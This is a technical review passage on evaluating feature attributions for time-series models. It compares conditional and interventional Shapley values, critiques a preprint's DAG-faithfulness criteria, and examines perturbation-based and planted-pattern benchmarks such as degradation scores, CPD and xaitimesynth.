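Under *f*₁, the conditional score of *X*₁ is 0.4, although *f*₁ does not use *X*₁. With neither reading known, the expected forecast is 0. Learning that *x*₁ = 1 raises the expected value of *X*₂, and therefore the expected forecast, to 0.8. If *X*₂ is already known, learning *x*₁ does not change the forecast. The conditional score is the average of these two changes, 0.8 and 0. The interventional score is 0, because fixing *X*₁ does not affect the values drawn for *X*₂.

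The interventional version has a problem with *f*₃, which simplifies to 2*X*₂ − 0.8*X*₁. Raising *X*₁ from its average to 1 lowers *f*₃ by 0.8 whatever the value of *X*₂, so *X*₁ scores −0.8. *X*₂ scores 1.6, and the two scores add up to the forecast of 0.8. The conditional version evaluates *f*₃ only on real series, where it equals *f*₁, so *X*₁ again scores 0.4.

| Model | Conditional score of *X*₁ | Interventional score of *X*₁ |
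|---|---|---|
| *f*₁, which never reads *X*₁ | 0.4 | 0 |
| *f*₂, which reads *X*₁ | 1.08 | 1 |
| *f*₃, which equals *f*₁ on all real data | 0.4 | −0.8 |

(The conditional score for *f*₂ assumes that the noise is zero on this occasion, so *x*₂ = 0.8, and that both readings are normally distributed with variance 1.) Gradients have the same difficulty with *f*₃ as interventional Shapley values. The slope with respect to *X*₁ is −0.8 everywhere, including at real inputs, because it measures the effect of changing one reading slightly while the other stays fixed, a change that never occurs in a real series.

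In a longer series, conditional scores spread credit to earlier time steps. Suppose each of three readings is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, the model returns the last reading, and all three equal 1. The conditional scores are 0.21, 0.29 and 0.49. A heatmap would show importance rising over the three steps, and a reader might conclude that the model tracks a trend, when the rise comes from the data and the model uses only the last value.

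### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over these two versions predates the preprint and began outside time-series work. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version on causal grounds. They argue that a model is a computer program whose inputs cause its output, so removing an input should mean setting that number independently of the others, however the quantities are related in the world. In their example, a model returns the first of two binary inputs that are always equal. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and the conditional version gives half of that difference, ¼, to the input the model ignores. They advise against trying to improve SHAP by computing the conditional average more accurately.

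Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, favour conditional Shapley values. When an exact relation links the inputs, a programmer can rewrite a model so that it never reads one of them, without changing its output on the data manifold, the region of input space that real data occupy. To test how this affects explanations, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data, yet the interventional value for sex fell to zero in the second. The conditional values were similar for both.

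An auditor looking for discrimination has reason to prefer the conditional result here. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more extreme case, in which models relied only on sensitive attributes such as racial background. Researchers brought the Shapley values for those attributes to zero by changing how the models behaved away from real data. However, a conditional score doesn't show whether the model uses sex itself or something correlated with it.

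Interventional scores can also go wrong without deliberate manipulation. Frye and colleagues generated points with 20 features, all noisy copies of the same hidden value of 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. The detector classified every point correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier would give its five highest scores to those five features. About a quarter of the interventional explanations failed to do so at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional explanations failed because their calculation mixed features from different points, which created new outliers. The same problem can arise in a time series, where splicing readings from different days can produce a jump that an anomaly detector would flag.

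Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of Shapley values depends on what the user wants to know. Their first case is a bank's model for predicting loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of the top features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because the model was linear in its log odds. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test produced.

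For their second case, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values assign some credit to the genes the model dropped. The interventional ranking also improved when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so a biologist could change the model instead of the Shapley value. Chen and colleagues consider the interventional version right for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

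Specialists in financial risk tend to worry more about impossible inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that interventional scores can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated. Conditional scores avoid impossible inputs, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that they require the analyst to model how the features depend on each other, and mistakes in that model carry over into the scores. For time series, *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) takes a conditional approach, explaining an anomaly by comparing it with normal states of the same system that occurred in a similar context.

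A user who knows the causal order of the readings does not have to choose between the two. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) splits each score into a direct and an indirect effect. If *X*₁ causes *X*₂, the score of 0.4 under *f*₁ is entirely indirect. Under *f*₂, the first reading has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0.4. Time order helps establish causal order, because a later reading cannot cause an earlier one, but two neighbouring readings may share a cause that nobody recorded.

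### Two conditions and a graph

The July preprint rejects both versions and requires a global explanation to meet two conditions. The first, on-manifold evaluation, is that scores may depend only on how the model behaves on inputs the data source can produce, so *f*₁ and *f*₃ must receive the same scores. The second, conditional separation, is that a reading must score zero if it is independent of the forecast given all the other readings.

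One way to measure what a reading adds is the variance that remains in the forecast when every other reading is known. If both readings in the toy series are normally distributed with variance 1, as in the table, then under *f*₁ knowing *X*₂ leaves no variance, so *X*₁ must score zero. Knowing only *X*₁ leaves a variance of 0.36, so *X*₂ may have a nonzero score. Under *f*₂, knowing only *X*₂ also leaves a variance of 0.36, so *X*₁ adds information too.

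The preprint uses this test to represent the model as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from a reading to the forecast if the reading still carries information about the forecast when all the other readings are known. An attribution gives a second graph, with an arrow to the forecast from each reading whose score exceeds a threshold. The preprint calls an explanation DAG-faithful if the two graphs are Markov-equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences. Because time fixes the direction of every arrow, the two graphs must in practice contain the same arrows. DAG-faithfulness therefore depends on which dependences exist, not on how strong they are.

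Conditional Shapley values satisfy on-manifold evaluation, but their 0.4 for *X*₁ under *f*₁ violates conditional separation. Interventional Shapley values correctly give zero under *f*₁ but violate on-manifold evaluation, because they give 0 for one model and −0.8 for another that behaves identically on real data. (Strictly, the −0.8 violates conditional separation too, since *X*₁ adds nothing to *X*₂ in the noiseless case.)

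This division of faults conflicts with the preprint's theorem that SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general. The proof uses a chain like the one behind *f*₁ and relies on the claim that both versions of SHAP give the first reading a non-zero score. This is wrong for the interventional version, because the output of *f*₁ is the same whatever *X*₁ is, so adding *X*₁ to any set of readings changes nothing. The preprint's results are consistent with this, since KernelSHAP, which fills in absent readings interventionally, gave *X*₁ a score of 0.00 under *f*₁.

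The theorem still holds, because it needs only one counterexample for each version, and *f*₃ provides one for the interventional version. But the explanation of the problem changes, because autocorrelation distorts conditional scores directly, whereas it harms interventional scores by making some combinations of readings impossible. The preprint's criticism based on *f*₁ also does not extend to LIME and TimeSHAP, as it claims, if these methods replace a reading without regard to its neighbours. They too then give zero to a reading that the model ignores, apart from sampling error.

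### What the experiments found

The preprint reports scores for *X*₁ under the three models in three tables. The correct score is zero for *f*₁ and *f*₃ and positive for *f*₂. Two of the tables cover marginal and gradient methods, and the preprint concludes from them that these methods give *X*₁ too much credit, either for a mediated dependence under *f*₁ or for a dependence that exists only outside the real data under *f*₃. The KernelSHAP result does not show the first error.

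The remaining table covers FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, which replace readings with values that fit the surrounding series.

| Method | *f*₁ (correct: 0) | *f*₂ (correct: above 0) | *f*₃ (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

None of the three methods reports a false dependence, but FIT and WinIT miss the true one in *f*₂, and Dynamask barely detects it. The preprint still presents these methods as the most promising starting point because they use replacements consistent with the data, and it suggests training better generators. The table only weakly supports this view, because a method that always returned zero would have produced the same results as FIT and WinIT. Their zeros under *f*₁ and *f*₃ therefore do not show that they distinguish direct from mediated dependence.

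WinIT does respond to direct dependence in other tests. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (Tunyi, 2026) simulated five systems of two to eight variables in which each next value is a weighted sum of past values. The model being explained was the true formula, so its weights gave the correct ranking of the inputs. Tunyi compared each method's ranking with the correct one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. WinIT scored between 0.72 and 0.94, TimeSHAP between 0.64 and 0.94, and Dynamask between −0.32 and 0.76.

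The two results may be compatible. A ranking depends only on order, so tiny scores can rank inputs correctly and still round to 0.00. Tunyi also uses a different standard for a correct explanation, namely the weights in the model's formula. Tunyi left integrated gradients out of this comparison because on a linear model they would have reproduced those weights exactly. The July preprint, by contrast, criticises gradients for picking up formula weights that make no difference on real data.

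### Objections to the two conditions

In the noiseless case, conditional separation removes too many arrows. The preprint says that *f*₃ has no arrow from *X*₁, because *X*₁ adds nothing once *X*₂ is known. But each reading determines the other exactly, so *X*₂ also adds nothing once *X*₁ is known. By the same test, the arrow from *X*₂ must also be removed, and the forecast then depends on nothing. This is true even of *f*₁, whose formula contains only *X*₂. An explanation that gave every reading zero would therefore count as DAG-faithful.

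Even very small amounts of noise bring the arrows back. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the forecasts of *f*₁ and *f*₃ typically differ by about 0.01. The graph for *f*₁ then has an arrow from *X*₂, and the graph for *f*₃ has arrows from both readings. With no noise, both graphs are empty. We cannot tell from a finite record whether two closely related readings determine each other exactly or only almost exactly, so we cannot determine the correct graph for such readings from the data.

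Noise also weakens the theoretical case against interventional scores. If it makes every combination of readings possible, however rare, then two models that agree on all possible data agree everywhere, and interventional Shapley values satisfy both of the preprint's conditions. This holds for most noisy series, but the practical problem remains. Training does little to constrain a model's outputs on combinations that almost never occur, so those outputs may be arbitrary.

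On-manifold evaluation is also the wrong requirement for anyone who wants to know how the model would respond to an intervention. Suppose a fault makes the first sensor read 0.1 too high. The forecast of *f*₁ stays the same, while the forecast of *f*₃ falls by 0.08. An engineer needs to know about that difference before the sensor fails, but an explanation that meets the on-manifold requirement cannot show it, because it does not appear in the past data. The engineer needs the −0.8 that the preprint counts as an error. Janzing and colleagues would call that score correct, because *f*₃ does respond to the first sensor.

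The preprint's proposed check for explanations on real data has the same problem. If an explanation has no arrow from a reading, changing only that reading should leave the forecast unchanged. Under *f*₃, changing only *X*₁ does change the forecast, so the explanation that the preprint presents as correct would fail the check. To avoid this, the check would have to use only changes that could occur in real data, and in the noiseless case there are none.

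### The transition tensor

The preprint proposes expressing global explanations as a transition tensor, an array with one entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time step. For a forecaster that reads 168 hours of demand, temperature and price and predicts the next value of all three, a flat attribution has 3 × 168 = 504 scores, while the tensor has 3 × 3 × 168 = 1,512 because it records each reading's effect on each of the three forecasts separately. A 24-hour forecast needs 24 times as many entries, or 36,288. The global tensor is the average of the tensors for individual inputs, and an arrow exists wherever one of its entries exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

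A tensor can show that temperature affects the demand forecast but not the price forecast, which a single score for temperature cannot show. However, the tensor format does not help separate direct from mediated dependence. For the two-step series, with one variable and one forecast value, the tensor has two entries, the same as a flat attribution, so any separation must come from how those entries are computed. The preprint is inconsistent on this point, since it first attributes the failures of existing methods to how they compute scores rather than to the format of the scores, but later calls the failure fundamentally representational.

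Averaging can also hide a true arrow if the individual scores carry signs, because positive and negative scores can cancel. Under *f*₂, the interventional score of *X*₁ is 1 when *x*₁ = 1 and −1 when *x*₁ = −1, and its average over the data is zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this.

Tunyi's method, KARMA, produces an array of influences by source variable, target variable and lag. It sorts the values of each variable into a few bins and estimates, for each recent history of bins, how often the model's forecast falls into each bin. To measure the influence of one entry in the history, it averages these frequencies over every bin the entry could take, then calculates the average distance between the original frequencies and the averaged ones. KARMA recovered the arrows exactly in three of the five simulated systems. In a fourth, it found all 7 true arrows but added 3 false ones, and in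 the largest it found 10 of 14.

KARMA does not guarantee either condition. It tries every bin for an entry regardless of the neighbouring values, which can create histories that never occur, but its error bounds assume that they all do. Binning can also reintroduce mediated dependence. If we know only that *X*₂ lies between 0.5 and 1, *X*₁ still gives information about where *X*₂ lies in that range, and so about the forecast of *f*₁.

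No practical method yet meets both conditions in general, which the preprint describes as the central open problem. The remaining variance used above would meet them in theory, but computing it requires the distribution of each reading given all the others, which for the three-variable forecaster means conditioning on 503 readings at a time. The preprint suggests conditioning on only the few readings that carry the relevant information, sorting values into bins, or running the test on a simpler surrogate of the model. Each of these approximations introduces its own errors.

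## Testing attributions by altering the series

The formula of *f*₁ shows which reading it uses, so we can check whether an attribution is right. We can't do this for a trained network, so the usual test is to alter the highest-scoring steps and see whether the output changes. If a heatmap marks steps 410 to 440 of a heart trace as decisive, overwriting them should lower the 0.93 output for "heart attack" much more than overwriting the same number of steps elsewhere.

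### The first tests on time series

Researchers had already tested explanations of image classifiers by blanking out the most relevant pixels. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to time series. The researchers altered every step whose score lay above the 90th percentile for its series and measured how much accuracy the model lost. One version set each of these steps to zero, and another replaced its value with the maximum minus that value. Because both versions treat steps in isolation, the researchers also altered whole stretches beginning at a high-scored step, either reversing the stretch or setting all its values to their mean. As a control, they altered the same number of randomly chosen steps, which should reduce accuracy less if the scores are right.

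They ran the test on ten datasets, one of heartbeats and nine from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled series. The table gives the average share of its accuracy that a small convolutional network lost. (DeepLIFT is a method that traces the output back through the network's layers.)

| Steps altered | Set to zero | Inverted | Stretch reversed | Stretch flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
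| Ranked by DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Ranked by SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Ranked by LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Inverting random steps did as much damage as inverting the steps that DeepLIFT ranked highest. The UCR series have a mean of zero, so inversion turns an average reading into a spike as high as the maximum, and a model may react to such spikes wherever they occur. Flattening stretches of the series produced a much clearer difference between ranked and random steps. On larger networks of the ResNet design, setting LIME's top steps to zero caused a drop of only 0.02, compared with 0.13 for random steps. Schlegel and colleagues suspect that LIME's linear surrogate cannot handle so many inputs. In *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models*, Schlegel, Keim and colleagues (2020) went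 on to preregister a benchmark that would rank attribution methods automatically by this kind of test.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much altering the series affects the model, because it also depends on the true labels. Jang and colleagues point out that if a classifier has learned a spurious cue, removing the time steps it relies on can raise its accuracy, so a correct explanation would appear to fail. Later tests mostly measure changes in the model's own output instead.

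### The degradation score

Some alterations move the output wherever they fall, so a large drop after altering the top-ranked steps may mean little. The degradation score corrects for this by comparing two orders of alteration. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, credit Šimić and colleagues with bringing this comparison from images to time series, and they define the score as

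DS = (1/*m*) Σᵢ [*q*ᵢ(least relevant first) − *q*ᵢ(most relevant first)]

Here *q*ᵢ is the probability of the class being explained after *i* alterations, and *m* is the number of alterations. Suppose a classifier gives this class a probability of 0.9 for the original series. Altering the three highest-ranked steps one after another changes the probability to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.4. Altering the three lowest-ranked steps instead gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.8. The degradation score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Reversing the ranking would give −0.4.

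The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the order made no difference on average. Baer and colleagues altered 2 per cent of the steps at a time and stopped at half the series, when the two orders had covered opposite halves of the steps. If every step were altered using a fixed replacement such as zero, both orders would produce the same series and so the same output.

### Inputs unlike the training data

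Altered series are often off-distribution, and the degradation score corrects for this only if they are equally far off-distribution in both orders, which they often are not. Setting a tall peak to zero distorts the series badly, while setting a reading of 0.01 to zero hardly changes it. Ranking the steps by their distance from zero, without using the model, might therefore still give a positive score.

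In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) tried to deal with this shift in the data. According to Baer and colleagues, Turbé's team included altered series in the model's training so that it would be familiar with such series when tested. The team also wanted to avoid tests that retrain the model after removing the top-ranked steps. A retrained model can pick up the same information from the remaining steps, so its accuracy is weak evidence of which steps the original model used.

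Training on altered series also has a drawback, because it produces a different function from training on ordinary series alone. A hospital that already uses a classifier and runs this test would be evaluating explanations of a new classifier. The results would apply to its patients only if it replaced the old classifier with the new one.

Another approach is to keep the alterations small. Baer and colleagues describe an indicator that scores explanations higher when the alterations change the prediction but the altered series still correlates closely with the original. This limits the overall distortion, but a thousand-step heart trace with one impossible reading can still correlate almost perfectly with the original.

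### The replacement value

Which attribution method scores best can depend on the values that replace the time steps. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) compared seven attribution methods under 16 kinds of replacement. Nine kinds replaced single steps, and the other seven replaced stretches a tenth as long as the series. They used three large UCR datasets: FordA and FordB, which contain 500-step series of sensor readings in two classes, and ElectricDevices, which has seven classes. For each series, they replaced more and more of the top-ranked steps, up to about three-quarters of the series, and recorded whether the predicted class changed.

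On FordA, occlusion, which scores a stretch of the series by blanking it out, did best when single time steps were set to zero. It flipped the model's prediction for 2,029 of 3,601 series, while the other six methods each flipped between 1,743 and 1,746. When stretches were instead set to a value below the normal range, the plain gradient method came first with 2,088 flips, KernelSHAP came second with 2,049, and occlusion came last with 1,639. But flips with such an extreme value came only after many alterations. Schlegel and Keim compare this to an attack on the model that does not show how it handles ordinary data.

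The near-ties on FordA are suspicious. For all nine replacements of single steps, six of the seven methods flipped between 1,743 and 1,746 series, or about 48.4 per cent. On FordB, the same six flipped 1,777 or 1,778 of 3,636 series under eight of the nine replacements, or 48.9 per cent. By Baer and colleagues' counts, one class makes up 48.7 per cent of the training data in FordA and 48.8 per cent in FordB. Most likely, the alterations pushed almost every series of one class into the other, and almost none the other way, whatever the ranking. If so, we can learn nothing about the six methods from most of these comparisons.

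Schlegel and Keim similarly suspected that the FordB network had learned to recognise one class by a particular range of values and assigned everything else to the other. Their networks had overfitted, with 99 per cent accuracy on FordB's training data and 70 per cent on its test data, and they analysed the training data partly to find such shortcuts.

They advise testing with several replacements and aggregating the results. Nguyen and colleagues, in work that Baer and colleagues summarise, go further and use the total loss of accuracy over many altered samples to recommend an explanation method for a dataset. An average is less likely to favour a method that happened to do well with one replacement. It still depends on which replacements the analyst includes, and those that barely change the output add little to it. In the tests by Baer and colleagues on FordA, inverting time steps gave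 no method a degradation score above 0.02, while setting them to zero gave scores of up to 0.21. If the average also covers several classifiers, it shows which method tends to work for that kind of data, but a different method may be best for the classifier in use.

### When the test and the method share a replacement

An attribution method can do well on a test because it removes readings in the same way as the test. Suppose a model adds two readings, *f*(*x*) = *x*₁ + *x*₂, the input is (5, 3) and the usual values are (4, 0). A method that removes readings by setting them to zero gives scores of 5 and 3 and ranks the first reading higher. A method that restores the usual values gives 1 and 3 and ranks the second higher. Both calculate their scores correctly, but the result of a test that alters each method's top-ranked reading depends on how it alters it. If the test sets the reading to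 zero, the output changes by 5 for the first method and 3 for the second, so the first does better. If the test restores the usual value, the changes are 1 and 3, so the second does better.

The benchmark by Mercier and colleagues may contain this bias. They started from a series of zeros, restored the original readings in order of importance, and counted how many the classifier needed before 90 per cent of its predictions matched the original ones. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, the classifier needed 6 per cent of the readings when feature ablation ranked them, 9 per cent with occlusion, 11 per cent with integrated gradients and 32 per cent with plain gradients. Methods that alter the input did better overall on this test, but gradient methods did better on infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of random changes to the input. Mercier and colleagues do not attribute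 the difference to a shared replacement, and their data do not settle whether it is the cause, because integrated gradients also used a baseline of zero and guided backpropagation, a gradient method, needed the fewest readings on the FordA dataset.

The study by Schlegel and Keim gives mixed evidence on whether occlusion benefits when the test uses the same replacement values as the method. Occlusion usually replaces readings with zeros, and on FordA it led only when the test used zeros or averages, which are close to zero in these data. On FordB and ElectricDevices, however, it came last under all 16 replacements. Sharing a replacement with the test can therefore help a method, but it is not always enough to make that method win. A simple precaution is to judge the methods with at least one replacement that none of them uses.

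### Scores that differ between classes

Baer and colleagues suspected that a replacement value could resemble one of the classes. If a classifier associates flat stretches near zero with "normal", setting the important steps of a normal series to zero could strengthen the prediction. The explanation would then score poorly on the test even if it was accurate.

To measure the effect, they trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each of four datasets, FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and Wafer (two classes, 152 steps per series), and explained up to 300 test series per class. The five attribution methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and feature occlusion. The replacements were zero, two kinds of random noise, a flipped sign, inversion, the average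 of the readings just before the step, and a range of constants from −2 to 2.

They then subtracted a penalty from the average degradation score. For two classes, the penalty at full strength is half the difference between the class averages:

DS(adjusted) = DS(average) − ½ |DS₁ − DS₀|

In the two-class datasets, each class supplied the same number of series, so the average is halfway between DS₁ and DS₀. Subtracting half their difference gives the lower of the two, so the adjusted score for these datasets is the score of the worse class. The next table uses the highest average score on each of the four datasets, which always came from feature occlusion.

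| Dataset and network | Replacement | Average score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Average of preceding readings | 0.329 | 0.038 |
| ElectricDevices, InceptionTime | Average of preceding readings | 0.290 | 0.229 |

On FordA, one class must have averaged about 0.41 and the other zero, so the apparently good result came entirely from the half of the series in the first class. ElectricDevices looks much better, but Baer and colleagues caution that with seven classes the penalty averages over every pair of classes and may understate the differences.

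The mix of classes in the test data can therefore change how a method is judged. On Wafer, the two class averages behind the 0.329 must be about 0.62 and 0.04. In the full test set, 89 per cent of the series belong to one class. The average over all series would be 0.56 if that class is the one with 0.62, and 0.10 if it is the other.

The experiments with constants support the idea that the replacement interacts with what the network has learned about each class. On both Ford datasets, a constant of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, while negative constants tended to push them below zero. But these results do not establish the mechanism, because a class could also score near zero if its attributions are wrong, or if its evidence is spread so evenly over the series that the order of alteration makes little difference. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series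 Feature Attributions* (2025) examines this question with artificial data.

Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class, applying the penalty, and testing each series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. The first two steps only reveal the problem, but the third might reduce it. They acknowledge that four datasets and two kinds of network are limited evidence, and that the patterns may partly reflect their own set-up.

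Averages can also hide differences between individual series. A method that works very well on half the series and fails on the rest can have the same average score as one that works moderately well on all of them. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore proposes plotting the whole distribution of score drops. When Baer and colleagues looked more closely at FordB, they found many scores clustered around zero even for the better methods.

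### Contributions that cancel

Removing several steps at once can also mislead if some raised the output and others lowered it, because their effects cancel. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of three steps, +3, −3 and +1. The first two are the most important, but removing both leaves the output unchanged, while removing the first and third changes it by 4. A test that removes the top two steps together would therefore give a higher score to a ranking with the first and third on top than to the correct one.

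Jang and colleagues remove the readings one at a time and add up the absolute changes. The correct ranking then gets 3 + 3 = 6 and the wrong one gets 3 + 1 = 4. For a classifier *F* that outputs a probability for every class, they define the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) as

CPD = Σₖ ‖*F*(*x*ₖ) − *F*(*x*ₖ₊₁)‖₁, for *k* = 0 to *K* − 1

where *x*ₖ is the series without its *k* highest-ranked readings and ‖·‖₁ adds the absolute changes over all classes. In a two-class model, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as 0.6, because the other class rises by the same amount. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same sum but removes the lowest-ranked readings first. A good explanation has a high CPD and a low CPP.

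The choice of test can reverse a comparison. On MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, Jang and colleagues explained predictions of death with integrated gradients and ranked the readings by signed score and by absolute score. Masking the top tenth all at once changed 14.5 per cent of predictions with the signed ranking and 2.6 per cent with the absolute ranking. Ranking by signed score selects only readings that push the prediction the same way, so their effects don't cancel. When 50 readings were removed one at a time, the absolute ranking had the higher cumulative prediction difference (CPD), 0.342 against 0.248.

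CPD has a weakness too, because it counts all changes in the output, even those that cancel out. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.8, back to 0.9 and down to 0.8 again, the cumulative change is three times the net change. An erratic response to unnatural inputs would also raise the total. Jang and colleagues also warn that alternately removing positive and negative readings could inflate a signed method's score. Removing only supporting readings can soon drive a probability close to zero, where it can fall little further, while alternating keeps it in a range where it can still move.

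### TIMING

TIMING, Jang and colleagues' variant of integrated gradients, keeps randomly selected stretches of the series unchanged while gradually scaling the rest down to zero. It averages each reading's gradients over the selections in which that reading is scaled down. To save time, it draws a new selection at each step of the scaling instead of computing a full integral for every selection. It takes about 0.04 seconds per series on MIMIC-III.

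The scores no longer have to add up to the change in output, so we can no longer use completeness to check the software. In the toy model *f*(*x*) = *x*₁*x*₂ at (2, 3), a reading scores 3 when both readings fade together and 6 when it fades alone. If the other reading fades half the time, each score averages 4.5, for a total of 9, although the output is 6.

Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other methods on a small recurrent network. The next table shows some of their MIMIC-III results. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn masks, as Dynamask does.

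| Method | Predictions unchanged after masking the top 20% at once (lower is better) | CPD over 50 readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.052 |
| WinIT | 0.989 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

ContraLSP was the best method on the older test and the worst of all 14 on the new one. Jang and colleagues think such reversals happen because mask methods give no importance to readings that count against the prediction. Removing those readings then changes the output, which results in a poor CPP.

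TIMING had the highest CPD on all six real datasets when the test replaced readings with zero. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 1.0 per cent on Freezer to 109.8 per cent on Boiler, both equipment datasets. The Freezer lead is negligible, because the scores of 0.409 and 0.405 have standard errors of about 0.11. Replacing readings with zero may also favour TIMING, which itself fades readings to zero. When the test used averages instead, TIMING only tied with GradientSHAP on MIMIC-III, at 0.250. On Boiler, however, it still scored 1.259 against 0.759 for integrated gradients, so the shared use of zeros cannot explain all of its success.

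Much of the improvement over earlier time-series methods came from integrated gradients alone, which had a CPD of 0.342 on MIMIC-III. Keeping random individual readings fixed raised this to between 0.350 and 0.354, and keeping segments fixed raised it to 0.366. When averages were used as the replacement, the corresponding figures were 0.172, about 0.175 and 0.177. These differ by at most 0.005, which is well within the standard error of 0.011.

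### What a good score establishes

A high degradation score means that, on the tested series, the chosen alterations lowered the predicted probability more at high-ranked steps than at low-ranked ones. It does not show which feature of the series the model responded to, which a clinician would want to know. If overwriting a stretch of a heart trace lowers the probability of "heart attack", the model may have been responding to the height of a wave, its timing, or a rhythm running through the whole trace that the alteration disrupted.

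The degradation score, CPD and CPP also use only the order of the attributions. Attributions of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to three time steps get the same result as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, although the first set describes a model that depends mostly on one step and the second a model that depends on all three about equally. The infidelity measure also uses the sizes of the attributions. Whether the attributions stay the same when the input contains a little noise is a separate question.

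Redundant readings can hide a real dependence. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two readings and both equal 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, and the output falls only when both are set to zero. A test that alters one reading would show no effect, even though the output depends only on these two readings. Neighbouring steps of a smooth series are often redundant in this way, so a correct attribution can get a low score if the test alters too few steps.

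Disagreements between studies are therefore hard to interpret. Schlegel and Keim found that plain gradients flipped more predictions on FordA than any other method under their most effective replacement. On the same dataset, Baer and colleagues found that plain gradients had negative degradation scores under all six of their main replacements. The two studies used different networks, and the first counted flips in the training data while the second averaged probabilities over test data, so each result could be correct for its own set-up. Artificial data with known answers do not necessarily resolve such conflicts. On one artificial dataset, the methods that best recovered the planted steps had lower CPDs than integrated gradients.

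## Testing attributions against planted patterns

Researchers can generate artificial series with a planted pattern instead of altering real ones. They make the class depend on the pattern, record its location, train a model on the data, and check whether the attributions highlight that location. For example, one class might be pure noise and the other the same kind of noise with a bump added at time steps 41 to 60.

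### Scoring a heatmap against a known place

Precision is the share of highlighted steps that lie inside the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern's steps that the heatmap highlights. Suppose a series of 100 steps contains a 20-step bump, and we highlight the ten highest-scoring steps. If eight of them fall on the bump, precision is 0.8 and recall is 8/20 = 0.4. If we highlight the top 40 steps instead and they include the whole bump, recall rises to 1 and precision falls to 0.5. Plotting precision against recall for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC-PR) summarises in one number how well the heatmap picks out the pattern.

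A random heatmap has an area of about *p*, the share of the series that the pattern occupies, so long patterns are easier to find by luck. A common correction is

AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

With the 20-step bump, *p* = 0.2, so an area of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.5. A random heatmap scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that highlights the pattern less than chance would scores below 0.

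Research groups used to write their own code for these tests. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a shared Python package that adds a pattern to a background, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, and records the pattern's position in every series. It also computes several scores, and the same heatmap can do well on some and badly on others. If the pattern is a 20-step bump and one of its steps has 90 per cent of the total attribution, relevance mass accuracy, the share of attribution inside the pattern, is at least 0.9. The heatmap also passes the pointing game, which checks only whether the highest-scoring step is inside the pattern. But its AUC-PR could be poor, because the other 19 steps may rank below the background.

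### Right times, wrong variables

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built the first large benchmark of this kind in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each series had 50 variables and 50 time steps. In most datasets, they added 1 to every reading in a box of variables and time steps for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. The box could stay in the middle or move between series, and cover more than 35 per cent of the readings or less than 5 per cent. In some datasets, the class depended on the box's position instead of the sign. They combined ten such designs with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets, on which they tested ten attribution methods and four network architectures.

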